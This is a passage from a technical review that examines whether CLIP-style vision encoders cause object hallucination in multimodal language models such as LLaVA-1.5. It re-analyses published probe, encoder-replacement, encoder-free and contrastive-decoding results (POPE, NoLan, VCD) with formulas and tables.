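$L$ is how sensitive the language model's output is to its input, $D$ is the greatest distance between any two input vectors, and $W$ is how far apart image vectors and text vectors are as groups. For LLaVA, Billa estimates $L = 0.29$, $D = 28.5$ and $W = 46.3$, which gives a limit of about 52,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 10.4 nats, so the limit is too high to show how much information LLaVA actually loses. Billa uses the product $LW$ mainly to rank models by how badly they should be affected.

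The most relevant test for CLIP compares two Prismatic models with the same connector design, language model (Vicuna-7B) and training recipe. One uses SigLIP as its vision encoder, and the other uses DINOv2, which was trained without text. Billa trained probes on the connector's output and on the language model's last layer.

| Probe accuracy (%), connector output → last layer | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
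|---|---|---|
| Object category | 79.2 → 79.2 | 80.4 → 81.9 |
| Number of objects | 59.4 → 61.4 | 59.8 → 64.7 |
| Object size | 67.9 → 68.8 | 66.9 → 69.9 |
| Spatial spread | 46.5 → 48.7 | 45.9 → 48.1 |

The theory predicts that the language model will make more use of SigLIP's features. The largest difference is in counting, where accuracy rose by 4.9 points with SigLIP and 2.0 with DINOv2. Repeated runs of a single probe typically varied by one to two points, so the other differences are hard to distinguish from noise, and there is no difference for spatial spread. We also can't tell from one pair of encoders whether training with text caused the difference, because SigLIP and DINOv2 also differ in their training images and methods. The ranking by $LW$ fails here too, since $LW$ is 53.7 for SigLIP and 20.2 for DINOv2, which makes SigLIP the worse match. Billa attributes this to the language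 model responding more strongly to text-like vectors.

A second experiment produced a larger effect. Billa found the directions in which the connector's outputs vary most and labelled a direction image-specific if text vectors vary less than half as much along it. In the DINOv2 model, removing 53 image-specific directions, which accounted for 71% of the variance, lowered the language model's prediction loss by 11.1%. Removing a similar number of text-like directions made almost no difference. In the SigLIP model, every change was below 1%. So some of the information DINOv2 supplies seems to worsen the language model's predictions, at least until the language model has been trained to use it. But a lower loss only shows that the model predicts a reference text better, and it may still make as many false statements about the picture.

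CLIP only partly fits this account. Billa classes it with SigLIP as a text-aligned encoder, but 71.9% of the variance in LLaVA's connector outputs lies in image-specific directions, about the same as for DINOv2 and far more than SigLIP's 24.6%. Yet every property that Billa probed in LLaVA became easier to decode as it passed through the language model, so a large image-specific share evidently doesn't stop a language model from using the features.

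If the language model is the mismatched part, training it should help even when the encoder and connector stay the same. Billa showed this for speech, where fine-tuning a speech model's language model to name the speaker's emotion raised accuracy from 17.3% to 61.8%. Gazak and colleagues found a similar result for vision using dot patterns, with nearly all of the improvement coming from the language model's layers.

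Current models still lose accuracy when they receive information as pictures. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in text questions with images of the things they name, and every model did worse. The loss was much smaller when the images showed the same words as printed text. This means most of the loss comes from recognising what is in natural images, rather than from getting information through the visual pathway. Recognition could fail in the encoder or later. Some of the loss may also come from ambiguous pictures, since a photograph of a Labrador could stand for "Labrador", "dog" or "pet".

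### Readable features and detailed features

Training with text seems to make an encoder's features easier for a language model to use, though critics of CLIP say the same training discards detail. When Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector, an automatic judge gave captions from the models with CLIP or SigLIP an average of 6.8 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for DINOv2. The rating covers hallucination as well as accuracy and completeness. Krojer and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 scored lower because it was not trained with language. However, individual DINOv2 tokens matched fitting words about as often as CLIP's did, so the frequency of these matches is a poor guide to caption quality.

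Learning from captions can also add detail. For images of printed words, CLIP's tokens matched the exact words shown, while DINOv2's matched generic ones such as "screenshot". Web captions often repeat text that appears in the image, so CLIP's training encourages it to recognize written words, unlike DINOv2's, which doesn't use captions.

Billa calls text-trained encoders "a workaround", arguing that they become readable by discarding visual information such as texture and spatial layout. Billa's probes of the encoders don't show this loss. SigLIP scored about the same as DINOv2 on the number of objects (59.4% vs. 58.1%), their size (65.4% vs. 66.7%) and their spread (47.8% vs. 47.0%). But Billa averaged the patch tokens before probing, which hides much of the layout, and didn't test texture, so SigLIP could still lack details that DINOv2 keeps.

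If both accounts are right, replacing CLIP with an encoder trained only on images could capture the missing visual details but in a form that the language model can't use. That is a reason to combine the two kinds of features, as Tong and colleagues did with CLIP and DINOv2. It also means that DINOv2 may record more of the picture than CLIP even if a model hallucinates more with it.

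## What happens when the encoder is repaired, replaced or removed

If CLIP causes hallucinations, a model with a better encoder should hallucinate less. Changing the encoder tests this more directly than using a probe. A probe can show that information is present in the features, but not whether different features would change the model's answers.

It is hard to change the encoder while keeping everything else the same. Researchers usually retrain the connector and the language model for each encoder, and two training runs can differ in how readily the model answers yes, regardless of the encoder. New encoders also often bring higher resolution, more tokens per image, more parameters and different training images. Any of these could reduce errors for reasons unrelated to the contrastive loss.

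### Fine-tuning CLIP on hard negatives

Liu and colleagues repaired CLIP by fine-tuning it with the 27 false captions of each OHD-Caps image as hard negatives. Let $u$ be the image embedding, $w^+$ the embedding of the image's own caption, $w^-$ the embedding of another image's caption in the batch, and $w^h$ the embedding of a hard negative. The image side of the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \frac{\exp(u \cdot w^+/\tau)}{\exp(u \cdot w^+/\tau) + \sum_{w^-}\exp(u \cdot w^-/\tau) + \sum_{w^h}\exp(u \cdot w^h/\tau)}$$

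Only the last sum is new. If the kitchen photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its correct caption and 0.295 to each of the 27 false ones, the correct caption gets a probability of only about 6% at a temperature of 0.01.

Liu and colleagues also added two margin losses:

$$L_1 = \max(0,\; m_1 - u \cdot w^+ + u \cdot w^*) \qquad L_2 = \max(0,\; m_2 - u \cdot w^h + u \cdot w^-)$$

Here $w^*$ is any wrong caption. $L_1$ is zero only if the right caption beats the wrong one by at least $m_1$. $L_2$ does the same for hard negatives against unrelated captions, because a caption that is right except for a chair still fits the kitchen better than one about football. The full loss is

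$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}}) + 0.1\,L_1 + 0.1\,L_2$$

with both margins set to 2. If the dot products are cosines, no two of them can differ by more than 2, so the model can never beat the margin. The two terms then push with constant force, and in opposite directions on the hard negatives. This may be why they added so little. For the smaller ViT-B/32, $L_1$ alone raised the OHD-Caps score by 0.4 points over hard negatives without margins, $L_2$ alone by 1.5, and both together by 2.4.

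### The repaired encoder inside LLaVA-1.5

Liu and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 from scratch with the original recipe, once with ordinary CLIP and once with the repaired version. When they trained the language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the repaired encoder raised the F1 score on POPE-style questions about NoCaps images from 80.2 to 83.2. When they trained the whole language model, the score rose only to 82.0. In their summary, they report the improvement from 80.2 to 83.2 next to the rise from 14.3% to 82.5%, but that rise was measured on a different encoder. LLaVA-1.5 used the larger 336-pixel version, which had risen from 23.3% to 88.8% on OHD-Caps.

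The table gives the results for full training, with the original encoder first and the repaired one second. The last two rows can be calculated from the published recall and share of yes answers, because half the questions are about objects that are present.

| LLaVA-1.5, original → repaired encoder (%) | COCO | Flickr30k | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 86.4 → 87.9 | 79.2 → 82.7 | 80.2 → 82.0 |
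| Accuracy, as published | 85.4 → 81.2 | 73.7 → 81.2 | 76.7 → 81.3 |
| Yes answers | 56.5 → 46.9 | 73.1 → 56.8 | 66.0 → 52.7 |
| Present objects missed | 8.1 → 14.9 | 3.1 → 12.0 | 7.3 → 16.0 |
| Absent objects confirmed | 21.1 → 8.7 | 49.3 → 25.6 | 39.3 → 21.4 |

Oh and Hwang cite the fall in COCO accuracy from 85.4% to 81.2% as a reason to doubt that the encoder is the main cause of hallucination. The 81.2% is almost certainly a misprint. A model that misses 14.9% of present objects and wrongly confirms 8.7% of absent ones has an accuracy of about 88%, and the published precision of 90.9% leads to the same figure. Accuracy on Flickr30k is also 81.2%, so someone may have copied that number into the wrong row. With LoRA, COCO accuracy rose from 85.7% to 88.3%. The repair therefore did not make LLaVA-1.5 worse on POPE.

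It did make the model much less likely to answer yes. Hallucinated objects fell by about half or more in all three collections, while missed objects roughly doubled on COCO and NoCaps and quadrupled on Flickr30k. A higher threshold for answering yes can produce this trade-off without any improvement in the model's vision.

The standard statistical model of yes/no tests can separate the two effects. It implies that removing only the original LLaVA-1.5's bias towards yes would have given an accuracy of about 86% on COCO, 83% on Flickr30k and 81% on NoCaps. With the repaired encoder, accuracy was about 88%, 81% and 81%. By this estimate, the repair improved the model's ability to tell present objects from absent ones on COCO, which supplied half of the fine-tuning images, but not on the other two. The LoRA results are slightly more favourable, with 82.6% on NoCaps compared with an estimated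 80% or so from removing the bias alone.

The baseline's bias also varies between studies. In tests by Shang and colleagues, an ordinary LLaVA-1.5 missed 21% of present objects and reported 9% of absent ones as present, so it already leaned toward answering no about as much as the repaired model does here. Some of the improvement that Liu and colleagues report may therefore depend on a baseline that answered yes unusually often.

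Free descriptions are a better test, because the model has to select what to mention. The share of COCO descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 56.4% to 55.0%, and the share of all mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 14.9% to 14.5%, while the descriptions stayed about the same length. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell further, from 35.4% to 31.7%, but the descriptions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the images.

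Repairing CLIP removed most of its errors on OHD-Caps but few of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations in free text. If those errors had been the main cause, the repair should have removed far more hallucinations. The patch tokens could still be a cause, though, because the repair may hardly have improved them. The fine-tuning loss acts on the image embedding, and Oh and Hwang found signs that much of what CLIP learned was in its text encoder, which LLaVA-1.5 discards.

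Other repairs reward visual detail more directly. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder using unCLIP, an image generator that takes CLIP's image embedding as its input. An earlier method, DIVA, does something similar with Stable Diffusion, which needs an extra network to translate CLIP's output. A more detailed embedding makes the picture easier to regenerate, even if no caption mentions the detail. But *GenHancer*, which describes a third method of this kind, concludes that perfect reconstruction doesn't always produce the most useful features.

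### Mixing CLIP with an image-only encoder

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues started with the original LLaVA, using a 13-billion-parameter language model. They kept its CLIP encoder and added DINOv2, which was trained on images without text. In their first method, Additive Mixture-of-Features, they multiplied CLIP's features by $\alpha$ and DINOv2's by $1-\alpha$, then passed the sum to the connector. They retrained the model for each value of $\alpha$ and tested it on MMVP, the benchmark of image pairs with nearly the same CLIP features, and on LLaVA's own instruction-following benchmark.

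| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 62.5% | 15.0 | 76.4 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 68.5 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 improves visual grounding but weakens instruction following. The decline on the right fits the idea that a language model finds CLIP's features easier to use. Weaker instruction following could also explain why the MMVP score falls again above 75% DINOv2, since a model that follows instructions badly will answer some questions wrongly even if it has the visual evidence.

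The gain on MMVP is harder to generalise. Tong and colleagues chose each pair of images because CLIP gave the two images similar embeddings and DINOv2 gave them different ones, so adding DINOv2 should help on these pairs even if neither encoder is better overall. All the MMVP scores in the table are also below 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

In the second method, Interleaved Mixture-of-Features, each encoder has its own connector. The language model receives the two sets of tokens alternately, in their original spatial order, rather than blended together.

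| | Pixels | Tokens | MMVP | Instruction following | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 224 | 256 | 5.5 | 81.8 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA | 336 | 576 | 6.0 | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA, interleaved | 224 | 512 | 16.7 | 82.8 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 | 576 | 24.7 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, interleaved | 224 | 512 | 28.0 | 82.7 | 86.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, interleaved | 336 | 1,152 | 31.3 | 81.8 | 86.7 |

Interleaving tripled the original LLaVA's MMVP score without reducing its instruction following. The number of tokens probably doesn't explain this, since going from 256 to 576 tokens with CLIP alone raised the score by only half a point. LLaVA-1.5 improved less. It gained 3.3 points (five pairs out of 150) with slightly fewer tokens than the baseline, and 6.6 points with twice as many. Its instruction following fell by two to three points. At 336 pixels, its accuracy at answering questions about text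 in images also fell, from 61.3% to 58.7%.

POPE scores barely changed. The original LLaVA stayed near 50%, the score of a model that always answers yes, so its encoder hardly affected its answers to these questions. LLaVA-1.5 gained 0.4 to 0.8 points. Interleaving CLIP with MAE, an encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, gave a similar score of 86.1. If missing detail in CLIP's features caused most of LLaVA-1.5's errors on POPE, adding a second encoder that records such detail should have raised the score more.

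### Replacing CLIP with other encoders

Replacing the encoder entirely tests more directly whether training on captions is the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, compared six encoders in the LLaVA-1.5 design, with Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) as the language model. They gave every encoder 336-pixel images and adjusted its output to 576 tokens of 1,024 numbers each, so resolution and token count can't explain differences in the results. The error rates below are calculated from their published accuracy and recall on POPE.

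| Encoder | Accuracy | Present objects missed | Absent objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.7 | 18.9 | 5.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.7 | 17.4 | 7.2 |
| EVA-02 | 87.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 86.6 | 18.1 | 8.7 |
| SAM (trained to outline objects) | 80.6 | 14.4 | 24.4 |
| Vary (trained to read text) | 74.2 | 12.6 | 39.0 |

The model with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, was exactly as accurate as the one with CLIP. It hallucinated slightly more objects and missed slightly fewer, but differences this small between single training runs could be chance. The equal accuracy is the clearest evidence that object hallucination does not require an encoder trained to match images with captions.

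Wang and colleagues also trained the encoders during instruction tuning, which could have made them more alike. This made little difference for CLIP, where accuracy was 87.0% with the encoder frozen and 87.7% with it trained. DINOv2 may have needed the training more, since models with DINOv2 wrote clearly worse captions than models with CLIP when Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector.

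Wang and colleagues found larger differences on VHBench-10, a benchmark they built to separate ten kinds of hallucination. They took 2,000 images with detailed captions and had GPT-4o-mini insert one error into each caption, such as a wrong colour or position. A model fails an item if it gives the false caption a higher probability than the true one.

| Error rate (%) | CLIP | DINOv2 | SAM | Vary |
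|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Colour | 4.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Shape | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Action | 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Counting | 7.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Relative position | 10.3 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Text in the image | 9.4 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 8.4 |

CLIP did best at identifying which objects are present and worse than DINOv2 on colour, shape, action, counting and position. This is what we would expect if the argument about one-sided captions is right. CLIP also did better than DINOv2 on text in images, which captions often repeat.

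However, Vary did better than CLIP on shapes and actions, which is odd for an encoder trained to read text. It also failed only 5.0% of the items about object categories, although the model using it had said that 39% of absent objects were present on POPE. The language model may often be able to pick out the true caption by its wording alone, since GPT-4o-mini made every false caption by altering a true one. Wang and colleagues also describe the CLIP model in this test as the original LLaVA, so it may differ from the others in more than its encoder. The results support blaming CLIP for some attribute errors, but testing the same captions without the images would make them much more convincing.

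Combining encoders helped a little. Adding the features of CLIP, ConvNeXt, EVA-02 and SAM raised POPE accuracy from 87.7% to 89.6%, mostly because the model missed fewer objects. It still answered "yes" to 5.4% of questions about absent objects, compared with 5.7% for CLIP alone. Including DINOv2 as well lowered accuracy to 88.2%. VisionWeaver, a method by Wang and colleagues that weights the encoders differently for each image, reached 89.5%. Changing the language model had an effect of similar size. With CLIP as the encoder, accuracy was 87.7% with Llama 3.2 and 85.7% with Qwen2.5.

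The largest comparison so far keeps every encoder frozen, as LLaVA-1.5 does. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained all 210 combinations of 70 encoders and three small language models on LLaVA-1.5's data. One of the encoders, Pixio, learns to reconstruct images and uses no captions. The table shows some of the results with Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters).

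| Encoder | POPE | Questions about text in images | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 89.2 | 32.6 | 49.8 |
| SigLIP 2, So400m/14, 224 pixels | 89.4 | 37.6 | 53.1 |
| Pixio, ViT-L/16 | 90.1 | 11.2 | 46.0 |

SigLIP 2 is a newer encoder that adds caption writing and image-only objectives to SigLIP's contrastive loss. It improved the average by more than three points but left the POPE score almost unchanged. With another language model, Qwen3, SigLIP 2 scored 90.0 on POPE and CLIP scored 85.2, so its apparent effect on hallucination depends on the language model.

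Pixio's result agrees with DINOv2's. The model using Pixio got about the same share of POPE questions wrong as the one using CLIP. Its average score was well below CLIP's, partly because of its main weakness, reading text. General accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for a hallucination score when comparing encoders.

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to predict which encoder suits a language model without training the combination. Their method, RAVEL, takes captioned images and finds each image's nearest neighbours according to the encoder. It then counts how many of those neighbours also have the most similar captions according to the language model. The result had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.90 with the average score. This suggests that an encoder that groups images the way a language model groups their captions tends to do well overall, but the correlation doesn't show that such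 an encoder reduces hallucination.

### Higher resolution

Low resolution could contribute to hallucinations even if CLIP's training does not, because no encoder can recover detail that resizing has removed. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (2026) tests LLaVA-1.5 with both the standard CLIP encoder and the 336-pixel version. With the 336-pixel version, the score on similarity hallucinations rose from 44.6 to 47.7, and the score on another kind of paired question rose from 33.7 to 34.9. Both gains are small, and the higher resolution also increases the number of tokens.

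Yang and colleagues' results cover a wider range. All the encoders below belong to the SigLIP 2 family and use patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so raising the image resolution from 256 × 256 to 512 × 512 pixels increases the number of patches from 256 to 1,024. The language model is again Qwen2.5.

| SigLIP 2 encoder | Test | 256 pixels | 384 pixels | 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | POPE | 82.0 | 89.3 | 88.7 |
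| Large | POPE | 89.3 | 89.7 | 91.4 |
| So400m | POPE | 91.6 | 91.6 | 84.9 |
| Base | Document questions | 11.9 | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| Large | Document questions | 15.4 | 18.9 | 25.1 |
| So400m | Document questions | 17.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 |

Higher resolution helped with documents every time, as we would expect for small print, but its effect on POPE was inconsistent. The Base encoder gained seven points between 256 and 384 pixels, while So400m lost nearly seven between 384 and 512. A change in how readily the retrained language model answers yes is a more plausible explanation for that loss than So400m becoming worse at detecting everyday objects when given more detail.

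Closely related versions of one encoder can differ by seven points on POPE, so a one-point difference between CLIP and Pixio doesn't show which is better. The comparisons can still rule out a very large advantage for encoders that never learned from captions. To measure smaller effects, researchers would need several training runs per encoder and separate counts of missed and hallucinated objects.

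### Models without a pretrained encoder

Some multimodal language models have no separate vision encoder. They cut the image into patches, turn each patch's pixels into a vector with a single linear layer, and feed the vectors to the language model. If such models hallucinate as much as LLaVA-1.5 does, neither contrastive training nor a separate encoder is necessary for hallucination.

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured how much these models use the image. They computed a model's average loss on the same text under three conditions: with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. The total benefit of the image then splits into two parts:

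$$L_{\text{grey}} - L_{\text{real}} = (L_{\text{grey}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}) + (L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{real}})$$

The first part is what the model gets from the patches regardless of their order, such as colours and textures. The second is what it gets from their arrangement, including most of its ability to read. Ge and colleagues trained small models from scratch and compared them with versions that had a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. The table shows the loss, in nats per token, for a model with 323 million parameters.

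| Loss | Captions, no encoder | Captions, SigLIP 2 | Documents, no encoder | Documents, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey image | 3.29 | 3.61 | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Shuffled image | 2.84 | 2.85 | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Real image | 2.61 | 2.12 | 1.52 | 0.92 |

With shuffled images, the models with and without the encoder did almost equally well. With real images, the encoder reduced the loss by 0.49 nats on captions and 0.60 on documents, so its advantage came from the arrangement of the patches. When the model had to read digits from a document, seeing the image raised accuracy from 62.4% to 89.9% with the encoder. Without the encoder, seeing the image added only 1.7 to 3.4 points across four model sizes.

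The advantage came from SigLIP 2's pretraining. When Ge and colleagues trained the same encoder design from random weights along with the language model, it extracted no more from the image over 8 billion tokens of training than the single linear layer did. So pretraining that includes matching images with captions supplied visual information that the language model did not quickly learn on its own. This weakens any argument against CLIP based on the claim that such training mainly harms vision, although SigLIP 2's additional objectives may account for part of the advantage.

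The small models without an encoder also show that a model can get better at describing images without getting much more information from them. On documents, the loss of the 323-million-parameter model fell by 0.83 nats between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens, but the image never contributed more than 0.11 nats. Nearly all of the improvement came from predicting the text better. We might expect a model like this to hallucinate often, since it writes fluently while using little information from the image.

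Larger public models without an encoder do learn to use the image. On the document images, Gemma 4 12B and the final versions of NEO and Mono-InternVL gained 0.53 to 0.76 nats from the arrangement of the patches, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with an encoder. All three make better use of document images than LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP and gained only 0.19. These three encoder-free models start from pretrained language models and train on far more image-text data than the small models did. Some other encoder-free models learn to imitate a pretrained encoder during training, which would make them a poor test of whether the encoder's influence is necessary.

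None of these results measures how often the models hallucinate. The extra visual information could come from reading digits correctly while the model still reports chairs that aren't there. The Gemma 4 family would suit a direct test because it includes models with and without an encoder. Researchers could compare their free-form descriptions as well as their POPE answers, though the models also differ in size.

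Models with DINOv2 and Pixio made about as many errors on POPE as models with CLIP, which is evidence that contrastive training on captions is not necessary for hallucination. CLIP could still cause some of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations, because different encoders can lead to similar error rates for different reasons. Comparing individual errors could help test this. If models with CLIP and DINOv2 report the same absent objects in the same images, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the language model or its training data.

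## How far the language model's own expectations explain hallucination

The last premise of the case against CLIP is that the language model fills gaps in the image features with plausible content. The model's language prior is what it predicts before taking the image into account. An error can depend on both a strong prior and weak vision, although papers often treat them as rival explanations of hallucination.

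### Weighing expectation against visual evidence

Suppose that a photograph shows a plate without a fork, and a user asks whether there is a fork beside the plate. Forks usually lie beside plates, so before using the image the model gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour, or 80%. The image features are three times as likely if there is no fork as if there is one. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$$

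The model still puts the probability of a fork at 4/7, or 57%, and answers yes. A better encoder would have prevented the error if it had produced features 20 times as likely without a fork, since the odds would then have been 4 to 20 and the probability 17%. A weaker expectation would also have prevented it. With even prior odds, the original 3-to-1 evidence against a fork would have lowered the probability to 25%.

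The language model may also give good evidence too little weight. Suppose the features favour "no fork" by 20 to 1, but the model gives the logarithm of that ratio only 40% of its proper weight. The evidence then counts as about 3.3 to 1, and the probability of a fork is 55%. The answer looks almost the same as in the first case, although this is a utilization failure and the first case was mainly a failure to record enough evidence.

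Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, found that real models combine evidence in roughly this way. They gave four small models an image and a text passage that supported different answers, then blurred the image, replaced words in the passage, or did both. They predicted the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer as

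$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the log-odds from the question alone, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image, and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights the model gives them. The researchers fitted the weights to cases with at most one degraded source. The formula then explained 69% to 86% of the variation in cases where both sources were degraded, compared with 45% to 61% for a rule that follows the more confident source.

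Blurring the image shifted the models towards the passage's answer, so other information had more influence when the visual evidence was weaker. But that information came from the prompt, not from the models' own expectations. Barua and colleagues also measured $e_V$ from the models' answers to the image alone. This measure would leave out any evidence that the encoder recorded but the language model never used, so the formula can't separate representation failures from utilization failures.

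### Answers that hardly depend on the image

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that language priors are the main source of object hallucination. In one example, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, but LLaVA-1.5 answers that there are seven whether or not it receives the picture.

To measure this more generally, they compared the model's output probabilities with the image, $p_m$, and without it, $p_u$:

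$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_y p_m(y) \log \frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

This divergence is zero if the image makes no difference. In POPE's random setting, the divergence averaged 1.20 for LLaVA-1.5's correct answers and 0.46 for its wrong ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that the language prior has more influence on the wrong answers.

Simple uncertainty could produce the same pattern. If the question alone leaves the model undecided between yes and no, an answer given with 95% confidence has a divergence of 0.49, and one given with 60% confidence has a divergence of 0.02. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, including when the encoder has missed the object. LLaVA-1.5 does seem nearly undecided without the image. It got 47.6% of the questions right, and its text-only answers had an average entropy of 0.695, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip. The match can't be exact,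 because divergence from a coin flip can't exceed 0.69.

A more basic problem with the text-only comparison is that "Is there a chair in the image?" doesn't mention a kitchen, so without the image the model can't use the association between kitchens and chairs. The published precision and recall imply that the model answered yes for about 45% of the objects that were present and 50% of those that were absent. The expectation that matters on POPE probably arises only after the model has recognised the scene, so a text-only comparison misses it.

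*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested two models on images that contradict what the models learned in training. Masking the image tokens that pointed to the usual answer raised accuracy on all five tasks, and by more than random masking did. This supports the possibility that the visual features themselves can trigger the expectation that leads to a wrong answer.

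### CLIP's answers on the questions LLaVA-1.5 gets wrong

Ren and colleagues also tested CLIP on the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. They compared the image embedding with the text "A photo of a [object]" and used the similarity to decide whether the object was present. CLIP had 83.01% accuracy, 83.71% precision and 98.33% recall. They conclude that the encoder can detect objects where LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates.

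The paper doesn't say how many of these failures involved absent objects, but the number can be derived from the three scores if "positive" means that the object is present. Out of 100 failures, let $n$ be the number with the object present. CLIP accepts $0.9833n$ of these and misses $0.0167n$. Its precision implies that it accepts $0.9833n/0.8371 = 1.1747n$ objects in total, so about $0.1913n$ of the accepted objects are absent. An accuracy of 83.01% means 16.99 errors:

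$$0.0167n + 0.1913n = 16.99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 81.7$$

About 82% of the failures were objects that LLaVA-1.5 had missed, which are not object hallucinations in the strict sense. Of every 100 failures, 18.3 involved absent objects. CLIP wrongly judged 15.6 of these to be present and rejected only 2.7, or about 15%. A program that always answered "present" would have been right on 81.7% of these questions, almost as often as CLIP.

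LLaVA-1.5's scores support this reading of "positive". In the same setting, its precision was 92.13% and its recall 72.80%. Over 3,000 questions, that works out to 408 missed objects and 93 hallucinated ones, so 81% of its errors were misses.

The 83% is therefore very weak evidence about hallucinated objects. CLIP also classified as present about 85% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated. That isn't good evidence against CLIP either, because CLIP classified nearly every object as present, and the similarity threshold may simply have been too low. Under the standard statistical model of yes/no tests, CLIP would classify about 70% of present objects and 70% of absent objects correctly at a neutral threshold. This estimate is rough because it rests on about 14 rejected absent objects and 7 missed present ones. It also applies to the image embedding, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use.

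### Subtracting the text-only prediction

Ren and colleagues propose a correction, also called NoLan, that changes how the model chooses words without any retraining. Let $l_m$ be the model's scores for each possible next word with the image, and $l_u$ its scores without it. The corrected probabilities are

$$p_{\text{NoLan}} = \text{softmax}\left[\,l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u)\,\right]$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Words that the image makes more likely get a higher score, and words that the image makes less likely get a lower one. The basic version sets $\alpha$ to 1. NoLan-Plus makes it larger when the two predictions are similar:

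$$\alpha = 0.8\left(\tanh\frac{1}{\gamma} + 1\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the average of the divergences in the two directions. In practice $\alpha$ may vary little. At the average divergences for correct and wrong answers, it would be 1.45 and 1.59.

For a yes/no question, the scores can be written as log-odds. If the text-only log-odds are $\pi$ and the image adds evidence $e$, the formula gives

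$$(1+\alpha)(\pi + e) - \alpha\pi = \pi + (1+\alpha)\,e$$

The correction leaves the prior unchanged and counts the visual evidence $1+\alpha$ times. In the fork example with $\alpha = 1$, the odds become $4 \times (1/3)^2 = 4/9$, and the probability of a fork falls from 57% to 31%. The correction would make the error worse if the features wrongly suggested a fork, but it would help whether the original problem was a strong prior, weak features or too little weight on good features. An improvement therefore wouldn't show which of these three problems caused the hallucination.

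The largest improvement for LLaVA-1.5 7B on POPE was 6.45 points, from 78.17% to 84.62%, in the popular setting with images from the GQA collection. But the baseline chose its answers at random according to the model's probabilities. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 assigns the correct answer "no" a probability of 91.2%, so random sampling produces "yes" 8.8% of the time. Greedy decoding avoids this error by always choosing the most likely word.

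The table compares the methods on COCO images. The last two columns are calculated from published scores for the 3,000 questions in the random setting.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Random (%) | Popular (%) | Adversarial (%) | Objects missed | Objects hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 83.3 | 81.9 | 79.0 | 408 | 93 |
| NoLan-Plus | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.8 | 358 | 32 |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 356 | 32 |

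Greedy decoding does almost as well as NoLan-Plus without any correction for language priors, scoring 80.9% against 81.2% on the adversarial questions about GQA images. This is because NoLan with $\alpha = 1$ squares the odds when the model is undecided without the image. Odds of 10.4 to 1 for "no" become 107 to 1, and the chance of sampling "yes" falls from 8.8% to 0.9%. The favoured answer stays the same, but the model gives it more consistently, as it also would under greedy decoding.

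### What contrastive decoding can show

NoLan is a form of contrastive decoding, which compares the model's normal output with its output on a damaged input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Other versions add a misleading instruction or keep only the least useful image tokens. The assumption is that the damaged input makes the model hallucinate more, so subtracting its output removes hallucinations.

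Yin and colleagues found that VCD's noisy images mostly make LLaVA-1.5 more likely to answer no. The error rates below are calculated from their published accuracies and shares of yes answers.

| Original image → noisy image (%) | Present objects missed | Absent objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 23.7 → 45.1 | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| GQA, adversarial | 15.1 → 37.2 | 23.1 → 19.8 |

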